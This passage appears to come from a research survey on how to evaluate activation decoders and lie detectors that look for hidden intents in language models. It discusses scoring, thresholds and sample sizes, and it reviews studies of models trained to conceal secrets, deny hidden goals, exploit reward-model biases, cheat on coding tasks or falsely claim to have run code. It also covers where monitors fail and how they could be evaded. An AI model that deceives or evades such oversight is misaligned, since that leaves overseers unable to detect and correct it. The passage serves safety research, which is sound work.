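The experiment's training was also supposed to remove the bad behavior, whereas a stress tester needs the model to keep its intent while becoming harder to read. Fitting a probe takes little compute, so the experiment could update its probes step by step as the model changed. An oracle that takes 18 hours to train would always be out of date unless the developer paused the model's training while retraining the oracle.

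## Scores, thresholds and sample sizes

In the example of repeated retraining, recovery after the tester adapted rose from 55% to 66%. With 20 models in each round, the difference is about two models. A more lenient judge or chance could produce it without any change in the decoder. To interpret such a figure, readers need to know how the tester scored the answers, where the threshold was, and how many separate intents the figure covers.

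### Ways to score an answer

Bersia and Gaintseva asked their oracles one question, "What is the secret word in this text?", and scored the replies in several ways. The simplest is exact match, which counts a success if the word appears anywhere in the reply. It is easy to reproduce but crude. It accepts "leafy" for "leaf" but rejects "foliage". It would also accept "flagship" for "flag", or a reply that said the word was not "moon" when it was.

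Judging replies by meaning is less strict than requiring the exact word. Claude Sonnet scored each reply from 0 to 3, with 3 for the word itself, 2 for a close neighbor such as "tree" for "leaf", and 1 for a broad category. Scores of 2 and 3 counted as recovering the meaning. A test of hidden motives needs this kind of judge because there are many correct ways to describe a motive. But the result depends on how close a reply must be to count. In one condition, the oracle named "moon" in 2 of 25 replies, and 5 of 25 passed when close neighbors counted.

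The tester can also ignore the reply and look at the probability the oracle gave the correct word, or at that word's rank among all possible tokens. This can reveal information that the reply leaves out. For one model that refused to discuss its secret, the judge found no correct answer in 25 replies, yet "book" had a median rank of 10 out of about 152,000 tokens. (Part of the discrepancy is sample size. Exact match on about 300 replies in the same condition found "book" in 9% of them, and something that happens 9% of the time has roughly a one in ten chance of not appearing in 25 tries.)

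A rank means little without a baseline, because common words rank high anyway. When the strict models refused to reveal their secrets, "book" had a median rank of 193, but it also ranked 400 when the same model was doing arithmetic or answering other unrelated questions. "Leaf" ranked 2,915 in refusals and 2,513 on unrelated questions, so its rank is no evidence that the oracle read the word during a refusal.

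Probability and rank also require an answer that fits in one token, which excludes answers like "subtly favors Russia's interests". The tester can get around this by asking a yes-or-no question and comparing the probabilities of the two answers, which gives every case a score. The tester can then use the scores to calculate the AUC, or choose a threshold and count the cases above it.

Bauer and colleagues recommend AUC as the default for yes-or-no tasks. AUC is much less sensitive than accuracy to the wording of the question, and it isn't affected by an oracle's bias toward answering "No", which explains how one oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83. AUC is a good way to check whether an oracle's scores contain a signal, but an auditor who has to act on the scores also needs a threshold. An oracle with a high AUC may still catch almost nothing at any threshold the auditor could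 tolerate.

### High AUC, few lies caught

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies probes, but it also tests an activation oracle on eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B. Each version has a hidden goal and denies it when asked. A model is lying when it denies its own goal but telling the truth when it denies another version's. The researchers added the follow-up question "Did you respond truthfully?" and filled in the answer "Yes." They then gave the oracle the activations from this text and asked it whether the assistant had been truthful. The oracle's score was the share of probability it put on "No".

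For each model, the researchers then set a threshold that no more than 2% of the honest denials exceeded, and counted the lies above it:

| Hidden behavior | AUC | Lies caught at 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Gets math wrong in English but not in Spanish | 0.80 | 18 of 282 (6%) |
| Praises the work of Anthropic researchers | 0.85 | 40 of 306 (13%) |
| Invents citations about AI safety | 0.89 | 33 of 108 (31%) |
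| Deflects requests that would harm animals | 0.96 | 64 of 153 (42%) |
| Promotes itself in comparisons | 0.93 | 115 of 261 (44%) |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.98 | 399 of 456 (88%) |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.99 | 573 of 621 (92%) |
| Recommends a fictional cloud provider | 1.00 | 252 of 255 (99%) |

The oracle missed most of the lies even when its AUC was high. It missed 94% on the model where its AUC was 0.80, and more than half where its AUC was 0.96.

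The reason is that AUC averages over every possible false-positive rate, including rates that no auditor would accept. If $T(f)$ is the share of lies caught at false-positive rate $f$, then

$$\text{AUC}=\int_0^1 T(f)\,df$$

The part of this integral below $f=0.02$ contributes at most 0.02, so a decoder that caught no lies until its false-positive rate passed 2% could still have an AUC of 0.98.

Ranking two tools by AUC can also put them in the wrong order. On the animal-welfare model, the oracle had a slightly higher AUC than the researchers' best type of probe (0.96 against 0.94), but at the 2% threshold the probe caught 77 lies and the oracle caught 64.

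The low score on the math model may not be entirely due to the oracle. The probes also did worst on this model, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the model doesn't fully believe it has the goal when nothing in the conversation calls for it. After they added an example of the model getting a math question wrong, a probe's AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

A much simpler baseline asks each model the same follow-up question and compares the model's own probabilities of admitting and denying the lie. It caught a median of 39% of lies at the 2% threshold, compared with 43% for the oracle. The oracle was clearly better on the two models that make assumptions about gender, but it added little on several of the others.

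### Thresholds that fail on new data

Hollinsworth and colleagues set each 2% threshold on the same honest denials they used to report the result. This is a reasonable way to compare tools, but the thresholds depend on very few answers. The self-promoting model had 209 honest denials, so 2% is about four answers. An auditor also couldn't copy the method directly, because it requires answers already known to be honest. The auditor might instead ask the model about dozens of strange goals it almost certainly doesn't have and treat those denials as honest.

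A fixed threshold of 0.5 would have been worse. On five of the eight models, the oracle scored most lies below 0.5, so that threshold would have missed them, even though honest denials scored close to 0 on every model.

A threshold set on one dataset may not carry over to another. In another experiment, the researchers set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 5% of honest examples held out from the training data. They then used the probes to detect when a hint had swayed a model's answer. On most models, the probe with the largest capacity flagged 0% to 7% of the honest answers, close to the intended 5%. On two of the smallest models, that probe and another flagged 20% to 97%. A tester who reports the intended false-positive rate without measuring the actual one could understate it by a factor of nearly 20.

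With some scores, no threshold gives a low false-positive rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol read transcripts of agents at work and rate each step's suspiciousness from 0 to 100. In one set of tasks, between 4.6% and 11.9% of the harmless steps either got the maximum score or triggered a refusal, which the researchers counted as the maximum. No threshold could therefore bring the false-positive rate down to 2%, although the AUC was between 0.92 and 0.96. Model judges that rate a decoder's descriptions can cause the same problem, because they tend to give round numbers and scores at the top of the scale.

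### Checking the judge against people

Most decoder evaluations rely on a model judge, and its mistakes go straight into the score. Let $s$ be the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts and $f$ the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. If the judge reports a recovery of $o$, the true recovery is

$$r=\frac{o-f}{s-f}$$

With $s=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, a reported recovery of 30% means a true recovery of 25%. If $f$ is actually 0.2, the true recovery is about 14%. The tester therefore has to measure both kinds of error, which requires having people grade some of the same outputs.

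Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the grader that decided whether an NLA's description showed that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the grader's verdicts matched theirs on 97%. The remaining six or so disagreements are compatible with a true disagreement rate of roughly 1% to 7%.

This is better evidence than many evaluations offer, but agreement alone can mislead when one answer is rare. If only 3% of descriptions showed suspicion, a grader that always answered "no" would also agree with people 97% of the time. The tester should report missed positives and false positives separately, and use a sample with plenty of both answers.

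Agreement also can't show that the people used the right rule. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the hard part was separating descriptions that refer to a test from those that only describe a task's format. They counted a reference to a "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a benchmark of difficult science questions) as awareness, but not a reference to an Indian chemistry exam. Someone else might say that a model can recognize a benchmark's style without suspecting that anyone is testing it. The 97% agreement means that the grader applied the researchers' distinction well.

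A different grader scored the reports of automated auditors. To tune it, two researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted its instructions until its grades matched theirs, then froze it. Freezing it was the right decision, but agreement on the reports used for tuning isn't an independent check. Even 22 matches in a row on new reports would be consistent with a true disagreement rate of almost 13%.

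A good test of the judge would use outputs from models with hidden intents and from their harmless counterparts. The human graders shouldn't know which model produced an output or what verdict the judge gave. At least two of them should grade the same outputs, because if they agree only 85% of the time, the scoring rule needs work before their disagreements with the judge can be counted as the judge's errors.

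Using a stronger model instead of people is cheaper and allows a much larger sample. Hollinsworth and colleagues used Claude Fable 5 to estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their training data were wrong. But such an estimate leaves out any mistake the two models share.

### From one token to thousands of transcripts

A judge's error rate on single descriptions can look harmless and still ruin a measurement that combines many of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flagged a transcript if any of 50 randomly chosen tokens had a flagged description. If each token has a 1% chance of a false flag and the errors are independent, the chance of falsely flagging the transcript is

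$$1-(1-0.01)^{50}\approx 0.39$$

To keep false alarms at 2% of transcripts, the error per token would have to be about 0.04%.

The real error rate in that study must have been far below 1%, since only 2 of the 50 control transcripts from Claude Code produced a flag. If errors are independent, the rate is about one false flag in 1,200 descriptions. Grading 186 descriptions is too few to confirm a rate that low, so the control transcripts are more informative here than the 97% agreement.

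Errors within a transcript are usually not independent, because neighboring activations are similar. If the false flags bunch together in a few transcripts, fewer transcripts will have one, and the 39% estimate will be too high. The tester should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on whole transcripts instead of calculating it from the rate for single tokens.

Requiring more than one flag greatly reduces false alarms. With the same 1% error per token, only 1.4% of harmless transcripts would have three or more false flags. But a three-flag rule would miss an intent that shows up at only one or two of the 50 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their rule arbitrary and advise using the results to compare conditions, not as absolute rates. Such comparisons should use the same number of tokens per transcript, because each extra token is another chance of a flag.

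How rare the intent is matters just as much. In the earlier alarm example, one case in 1,000 was deceptive and the decoder detected 80% of those. With a false-positive rate of 2% instead of 1%, it would raise 80 true alarms and 1,998 false ones in 100,000 cases:

$$\frac{80}{80+1998}\approx 0.04$$

About 4% of the alarms are true. For half of them to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.08%. Showing at 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about 3,700 harmless transcripts with no false alarms. If the false-positive rate stayed the same and the detection rate were 6%, as for the math model, only 3 alarms in 1,000 would be true.

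### How many intents are enough

Imagine that a decoder names every intent in a test with 14 of them, which is the number of behaviors in AuditBench. If its true miss rate is $m$, and the intents are independent draws from the kind the auditor cares about, the chance of a perfect score is $(1-m)^{14}$. This falls to 5% when

$$m=1-0.05^{1/14}\approx 0.19$$

At 95% confidence, a perfect score still allows a true miss rate of about 19%. To lower that limit to 5%, the decoder would have to name 59 intents without a miss. If it missed one, the tester would need 93 intents in total.

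If the auditor starts with a 10% probability of a hidden intent, as in the earlier examples, an audit that finds nothing lowers it to about 2% with a 19% miss rate and about 0.6% with a 5% miss rate. These figures are optimistic, because nobody can draw a random sample of the intents that real models might have. AuditBench's 56 models don't solve this problem, because they cover only 14 behaviors, with four models for each.

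Testers often have far more readings than intents, and it is tempting to count the readings. Say that a tester reads each of 14 intents 50 times, for a total of 700. Readings of the same intent tend to succeed or fail together, because some intents are easier to read than others. If the correlation between them is $\rho$, then $n$ intents with $k$ readings each are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

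independent readings. With a correlation of 0.5, this is $700/25.5$, or about 27. Taking more readings barely helps. Even with an unlimited number per intent, the total could never exceed $14/0.5=28$. Adding 14 new intents would double it.

If 700 independent readings contained no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate would be 0.4%, compared with about 10% for 27 readings.

A tester can avoid most of this problem by resampling whole groups when calculating a confidence interval. For the oracle results, Hollinsworth and colleagues repeatedly drew questions at random, kept each question's answers together, and measured how much the AUC varied. For a test of Chinese models on politically sensitive topics, they resampled individual answers instead. Each model had at least 100 honest answers, but these came from only 2 to 22 questions, and the researchers warn that the resulting intervals are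 too narrow.

Resampling questions only measures uncertainty about one model organism, so a claim about new intents requires resampling intents. The interval for the oracle's AUC was 0.99 to 1.00 on the model that assumes the user is a woman, but 0.74 to 0.85 on the math model. A tester who had measured only the first model would have confidently predicted a much too high AUC for the math model.

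### The average and the worst case

A decoder's average score over intents depends on which intents the tester included. Adding ten easy secret words raises the average but doesn't help an auditor find a motive that is hard to decode. If an audit finds nothing, the decoder's score on the intent it decodes worst is the one that matters, because a model with that intent would be most likely to pass.

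The averages in Bersia and Gaintseva's blind-spot experiments hide large differences between secret words. When cooperative models gave hints, the specialized oracles named the secret word 35% of the time, but their accuracy ranged from 14% for "leaf" to 47% for "flag". The standard oracle did much better overall, but was just as uneven in a harder condition where the model's reply was a fixed neutral sentence such as "I understand". Its accuracy there averaged 68%, with 98% for "book" and 34% for "leaf".

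A report should therefore list every intent with its number of readings and successes, and state the lowest result next to the average. The lowest result partly reflects bad luck. Suppose a decoder recovers each of 14 intents exactly 80% of the time, and the tester takes 25 independent readings of each. The lowest of the 14 scores would typically be around 65%, even though the intents are equally hard. Retesting the worst intent on fresh readings would show how much of the gap is real.

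### Searches and choices made after seeing results

An ordinary confidence interval assumes that earlier results had no influence on which cases the tester tried. An adaptive search violates this assumption because it uses each result to choose the next case. The failure rate on randomly chosen conversations therefore doesn't describe how the decoder would perform under an adaptive search.

Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't fix this. A tester could run an old search 10,000 times, get a very narrow interval, and learn nothing about a new search. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) acknowledges this limit in one of its own analyses, which changes the assessor but keeps the recorded stream of events fixed. The paper notes that this does not test an attacker who optimizes again after the change. The problem also affects comparisons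 between systems. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites research by Chouldechova and colleagues, who concluded that attack success rates from different systems rarely meet the conditions for a valid comparison.

The tester can still get a meaningful interval by fixing the search procedure and its budget, running the whole procedure separately on each of many new intents, and recording one result per intent. An ordinary interval then applies to the share of intents that stay readable after such a search. If the test has several rounds, each round's interval applies only to the version of the decoder used in that round.

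Testers can also inflate a score unintentionally by trying several questions, layers or thresholds and reporting the best result. Donnelly and colleagues tried 18 combinations of question and layer. If these were independent and all performed at chance, and each AUC had a standard error of 0.05, the best AUC would still average about 0.59. A question's wording can change the score substantially even when nobody is looking for a favorable result. In *Telling FIBS*, switching the follow-up question changed a probe's AUC by up to 0.33 on the smallest Qwen model, but by no more than 0.06 on the larger ones.

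For this reason, the tester should choose all of the following on development models and write them down before running the final test:

- the questions, read sites and number of samples
- the judge, its instructions and the scoring rule
- the threshold, the harmless cases used to set it, and the highest acceptable false-positive rate
- the number of intents, the rules for excluding a model, and when the test will stop

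The tester can still explore afterwards, as long as the report labels those results as exploratory and tests any promising ones on new intents.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* registered a prediction that 40 runs without an attack would produce no events on one channel. One run failed to execute, and the other 39 produced no events. The paper records the prediction as missed because the plan called for 40 runs. The failed run made no important difference here, but a decoder test that drops a few failed runs without reporting them could easily drop the ones in which the decoder would have missed the intent.

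## What published decoder evaluations test and leave out

Researchers usually evaluate a decoder to show that a new method works, or works better than an older one. They can do that without harmless control models, white-box searches or much else that an auditor would want before concluding anything from a decoder's failure to report something. The omissions become a problem only when somebody cites the results to support a claim the researchers weren't testing.

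### LatentQA

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) wanted to show in *LatentQA* that a language model could learn to answer open-ended questions about activations. In one test, the target model followed a system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation), and the decoder had to work out those instructions without seeing them. Because the instructions were in the target model's prompt, text inversion could have helped the decoder.

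Public secret-word models appeared the following year. Karvonen and colleagues used them, along with two other kinds of secret-keeping model, to test decoders trained only on LatentQA's data. These decoders did about as well as the best earlier methods that read a model's internals, but their accuracy depended heavily on the learning rate. On the models that had learned the user's gender, accuracy was 91% with the best learning rate and 65% with the second best. An auditor wouldn't know the correct answers, and so couldn't use accuracy to choose between the two rates. Decoders trained on the same data also did poorly at finding secret words in Qwen3-8B.

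### Activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues designed their own evaluation to test whether more varied training would help a decoder with tasks unlike those it was trained on. They used the three families of secret-keeping models from Cywiński and colleagues, which hide a word, the user's gender or an encoded instruction. They asked the models directly for the secret, and the models replied without revealing it. They then gave the decoder the activations and a single direct question.

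The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. For the encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracle gave the right gender 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On two of the three tasks, it did at least as well as the best method that needs no activations, which has the model continue a user message that begins "The secret is".

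These scores depended on how the oracle was used. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each kind of secret and kept whichever did better on a separate set of prompts. Using separate prompts reduces the risk of favoring a question that did well by luck, but they still chose it using models with the same kinds of secret. The main results used activations from every token, although the oracle found secret words noticeably more often when it read only the token that opens the model's turn. The researchers point out that an auditor who doesn't have known answers may be unable to adjust the questions and tokens in this way.

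None of the reported secret-keeping tests used a model without a secret, so the 21% doesn't show how often the oracle would name a word when there was none to find. It might do so often, since the question "What is the secret word in this text?" presupposes that there is one, and Karvonen and colleagues observe that oracles tend to guess when they have little information.

In another test, the researchers made six models by fine-tuning two base models on risky financial advice, dangerous advice about extreme sports, or bad medical advice. Ordinary chat made up half of the training data. The oracle received the difference between each fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on the first ten tokens of a request for a joke. A GPT-5 agent read ten of the oracle's answers, talked to both models and guessed what the training had been about. A grader then scored the guess from 1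 to 5.

The oracle and an existing tool for comparing models both averaged about 2, slightly better than agents that could only talk to the models. A 2 means the agent identified the topic, such as finance, without noticing that the advice was bad. Karvonen and colleagues consider this close to the highest possible score, because only one of the six models showed much bad behavior outside its topic. However, an agent earns a 3 for naming the topic and hinting that something is wrong with it, and the models still gave bad advice on their own topics. The test is evidence that an oracle can reveal the topic of fine-tuning, but not that it can reveal a harmful disposition.

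The evaluation is more convincing on the question it was designed for. The full training mixture gave the best result in ten of twelve combinations of model and task. More data alone can't explain the improvement, because when two Qwen3-8B oracles were each trained on 400,000 examples, the one whose training included context prediction did better on most measures.

### Predictive concept decoders

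A reader can't tell which part of an activation led an oracle to its answer. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, tried to solve this problem by making the decoder work from a short list of concepts. An encoder first compresses each activation $a$:

$$a'=W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}\,a+b\right)$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b$ score each of 32,768 concepts, TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns the result into a vector. The decoder receives this vector and a question, but not the original activation. Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer. A separate automated process labels each concept by examining the texts that activate it.

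The encoder and decoder first train together on web text, using the concepts from 16 tokens to predict the next 16. The decoder then learns to answer questions about what Llama 3.1 8B has assumed about a user, such as marital status. The data includes only dialogues in which Llama's answers to several questions agreed with the labeled assumption, so each label has some support in the model's behavior.

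Huang and colleagues trained on 78 user attributes and tested on two others, gender and age. With enough pretraining, the concept decoder did about as well as a LatentQA decoder that read the full activations. This supports their main claim about this task, that a decoder loses little accuracy when everything must pass through a few concepts. This restriction did reduce performance on some more complex tasks.

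Keeping whole attributes out of training is a strength of the test, but it does this for only two. The decoder could also pass by text inversion. In one example, the system prompt mentions that the user is a woman, and the user then asks about brain fog. The decoder reads only the activations from the user's message, but these may still encode wording from the system prompt.

In other case studies, the decoder detected attempts to bypass the model's safety training, secret hints the model had used, and concepts the researchers had implanted. Huang and colleagues report that it did better than a LatentQA decoder and better than asking the model directly.

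Tracing a decoder's answer to its source is useful, but it doesn't show that the answer is true. When Llama refuses a harmful request, it typically cites the user's safety, while the decoder cites legal liability. Concepts related to liability were indeed active, and Huang and colleagues suggest that liability may have influenced the refusals. But the decoder receives only the active concepts as input, so their activity explains its answer and isn't independent evidence of why Llama refused. A better test would be to suppress the liability concepts and check whether Llama still refuses.

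### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLA descriptions became more informative during training, whether they varied with a model's suspicion of being tested, and whether they helped in an audit.

#### Five tests with known answers

To track progress during training, the researchers chose five tasks where they could predict what an activation should contain. Some concern user traits evident from the context, such as gender or occupation. Bazzani and Mossing describe another task in which a black square marks either the correct option or a wrong one throughout about 30 multiple-choice questions, and the NLA's descriptions should reveal which kind of option it marks.

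Scores improved during training for all three NLAs, which decode activations from Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification task.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that a language model with the full text would do well on all five tests. They use the tests to compare NLAs with one another, not to show that an NLA reveals anything a reader of the transcript would miss. That comparison doesn't need a text-only baseline, but without one, an auditor can learn little from the scores about how useful an NLA would be.

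#### Three ways to change a suspicion

Nobody can observe whether Opus 4.6 believes it is being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken that belief and checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed in the expected direction.

One comparison was between 16 evaluations and real use. The controls were the Claude Code transcripts, ordinary user conversations, and a harder set of conversations that can look like safety tests because they contain harmful content or attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The rate of apparent suspicion was low in the controls but not zero. Another comparison used the more natural rewrites of evaluation prompts, which lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

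The remaining manipulation changed the model's activations directly. The researchers recorded activations from a prompt stating that the model was being tested, and from a matched prompt without that statement. They then added the difference between the two to the model's activations at every layer, or subtracted it. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the difference increased the share of transcripts in which the NLA's descriptions showed suspicion, and subtracting it reduced that share. This happened even on question sets such as MMLU, where the model never voiced suspicion.

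The steering result has a weakness that the other two don't share. The researchers had just added a vector associated with testing to the activations the NLA read, so the NLA may have detected that vector whatever the model believed. Rewriting the prompts avoids this problem but also changes their style. Agreement among the three manipulations is stronger evidence than any one of them, because a single alternative explanation doesn't easily cover all three. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude only that the measurements rise and fall with the model's suspicion.

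#### The audit and its controls

The audited model was the version of Haiku 3.5 that exploits errors in reward models. Its training included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them.

In earlier work, automated auditors had found this motive with a sparse autoencoder only when the autoencoder had trained on the invented documents. It might then have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search for incriminating text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained their NLA and a new sparse autoencoder on general data that didn't include the documents. They also varied how much of the audited model's own training data the auditor could search:

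| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of adding the NLA |
|---|---|
| None | The auditor sometimes found the motive, which it rarely did otherwise |
| Pretraining data only, including the invented documents | No benefit, because searching already worked well |
| All training data | The auditor found the motive more often |

Auditors with only the pretraining data did better than those with all the training data. They often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, while auditors with all the data mostly looked through the later training data. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any condition. The NLA helped auditors connect a quirk to the motive behind it, but didn't significantly increase the number of individual quirks they found.

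These controls rule out the NLA's own training data as the source of what it knew about the Oxford study. But the NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from the invented documents. When the model put chocolate in a recipe, the NLA might have read the motive from the activation, or it might have recognized a chocolate recipe and recalled the study from its own weights.

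Running the same NLA on the original Haiku 3.5 as it writes a chocolate recipe would help separate these explanations. If the descriptions still mentioned known biases of reward models, the NLA would be supplying the motive from its own knowledge. The source of the motive matters for the claim that NLAs read motives from activations, and for whether the method would work when the NLA starts from a different version of the model, though an auditor might not care where a correct lead came from.

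Two other choices may have helped the NLA. The researchers read the layer where an earlier study had located a feature for reward-model bias, and NLAs trained on a later layer missed the motive. They also extended an existing grading rule to give credit when an auditor showed from the model's internals that the model knew about the biases. The change was reasonable because the old rule had undervalued such evidence, but it is also the kind of evidence an NLA supplies. Auditing several models with the layer and grading rule fixed beforehand would show how much either choice mattered.

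### Oracles and monitors that read the transcript

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares an activation oracle with several monitors that don't decode activations. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behavior in a separate role, called the observer, which shares the assistant's weights and sees the whole conversation. The oracle was one of the baselines, so the experiment was not primarily a test of decoders.

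The researchers used five kinds of behavior:

- changing an ethical judgment to agree with the user
- giving a different answer to a science question when the user mentions a harmful purpose
- cheating on programming tasks that have no honest solution
- falsely claiming to have run code or to be human
- letting irrelevant values influence a numerical estimate

Many of the labels came from sampling the model repeatedly under different conditions. For example, the researchers counted an ethical judgment as swayed only if the model gave a stable answer to neutral versions of the question and then switched to the user's opposite view in at least four of five responses. This is good evidence that the user influenced the answer, and it doesn't depend on the model's self-reports.

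| Monitor | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant fine-tuned for honesty, asked afterwards | 0.864 |
| GLM-5.3, a much larger model, reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Original Qwen model reading the transcript as an outside text | 0.793 |
| Original assistant, asked afterwards | 0.776 |

The oracle and the Qwen model reading the transcript performed almost equally well. This agrees with the early result from Bauer and colleagues for a text reader with similar training. The researchers didn't test models fine-tuned to have hidden objectives, for which a decoder is more likely to add something beyond the transcript.

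The oracle did best on a different task, predicting features of a response before the model wrote it. It answered 71% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 63% for the observer and 50% for the same Qwen model reading the prompt as an outside text. However, the oracle had been trained partly to predict responses, and the developers of its training recipe built the dataset the questions came from.

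The researchers attribute some of the observer's lead to the weights it shares with the assistant. As evidence, they report that two larger models they trained on the observer's data averaged only 0.684 and 0.647. But GLM-5.3 reached 0.828 without that training, so the two models may have learned the task badly. It is therefore unclear how much of the observer's advantage comes from access to the assistant's internal computation.

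The experiment also shows that ordinary changes to a target model can affect a decoder. After the observer training, the oracle's mean AUC on the changed assistant rose to 0.849. When the researchers instead trained the assistant to answer questions about its behavior, the oracle's AUC for detecting false claims about running code dropped from 0.858 to 0.684. They had not trained the assistant to resist the oracle, and they don't know why the AUC dropped.

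Another oracle was trained on the observer's data instead of the usual training data. On the changed assistant, it scored 0.950 for detecting cheating, up from 0.808, but it did worse on the other four behaviors, and its mean score was 0.817. The cheating test has only 40 cases, which gives the lower score a standard error of about 0.07, so even that improvement is uncertain.

### The same seven questions for each evaluation

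The comparison below covers these evaluations and others from earlier sections. A "yes" requires the following:

1. **Known hidden intent:** the testers planted a secret, goal or motive in the model.
2. **Trained to conceal:** training taught the model to withhold or deny it.
3. **Held-out intents:** the final score comes from intents that nobody used to train or tune the decoder.
4. **Text and knowledge controls:** the testers checked whether the decoder could answer from the text or from its own knowledge.
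5. **False positives:** the testers measured a rate at a fixed threshold, on cases without what the decoder was looking for.
6. **White-box search:** the testers used the decoder's weights to look for failures.
7. **Retrained decoder:** the developers retrained the decoder on its failures, and the testers then searched again.

"Partly" covers incomplete versions, such as planting a fact instead of an intent. "No" means the design doesn't include the element. "Not reported" means the paper gives no such result, though someone may have tried. "Not in main text" applies only to the body of the paper. A blank means the answer is unknown.

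| Evaluation and its purpose | Known hidden intent | Trained to conceal | Held-out intents | Text and knowledge controls | False positives | White-box search | Retrained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues: does varied training make oracles more general? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Not reported | Not reported | No |
| Huang and colleagues: can a decoder work from a few traceable concepts? | Partly | | Partly | Partly | | | |
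| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues: are NLA descriptions informative and useful in audits? | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Not in main text | Not in main text |
| Bazzani and Mossing: which auditing abilities improve with NLA training? | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Partly | Partly | Not reported | Partly |
| *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*: can a model learn to report on itself? | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Not reported | Partly |
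| Sheshadri and colleagues (AuditBench): which tools help an investigator? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | | Not reported | Not reported |
| Li and colleagues: do decoders convey more than the text? | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Not reported | Not reported |
| Jakkli and colleagues: are oracles useful on ordinary reasoning? | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly | Not reported | No |
| Bauer and colleagues (AObench): does a new recipe improve oracles? | Yes | Yes | Not in main text | Partly | Partly | Not in main text | Partly |
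| Denamganaï: can an NLA's description separate true claims from false ones? | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Not reported | Not reported |
| Dingeto: does reconstruction depend on specific claims? | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Bersia and Gaintseva: does training an oracle on a secret-keeping model help it read the secret? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | | Not reported | Partly |
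| *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*: can an NLA describe what fine-tuning changed? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues (*Telling FIBS*): how well do lie detectors work? | Yes | Yes | | Partly | Yes | | |

Planted intents are the most common element, used in eight of the fourteen evaluations. In all eight, the model has learned to withhold its secret, but most of the secrets are single words or simple facts. AuditBench, *Telling FIBS* and the NLA audit come closer to the goals and motives that worry auditors, though the NLA audit covers only one.

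Nearly every study has some control for what could be inferred from the text or prior knowledge, often a comparison with a model that reads the transcript. But the two studies with the most thorough controls, by Li and colleagues and by Jakkli and colleagues, don't use models with hidden intents. The evidence that decoders detect more than the text therefore comes mostly from different experiments than the evidence that they find hidden intents. Torrielli and colleagues tested both together for single-word secrets, by decoding activations on identical text from models with different secrets. Nobody has published an equally strict comparison for motives.

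Held-out intents and usable false-positive rates are much rarer, with one study fully covering each. The study of activation differences kept seven secret words out of both training and tuning. *Telling FIBS* measured how many lies an oracle detected while wrongly flagging 2% of honest denials. Other studies counted false claims or wrong answers, but these counts don't show how often a decoder would flag a harmless model that looks suspicious.

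None of the fourteen evaluations in the table gets a full "yes" for a white-box search or for a retrained decoder. Dingeto gets a "partly" for including an adversary who edited an NLA's descriptions. Several groups retrained decoders or improved their recipes, then scored them on existing tests without a new search for failures. The small preliminary study of NLA evasion, which isn't in the table, did test whether a model could evade a decoder.

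No evaluation in the table has a full "yes" for more than three of the seven elements. Some gaps would be fairly easy to close. Researchers already reuse the AuditBench and secret-word models, so a tester could add harmless matches, text-only baselines and a fixed false-positive rate without a new method. A white-box search followed by retraining and another search would take far more work and would need people trying to make the decoder fail.
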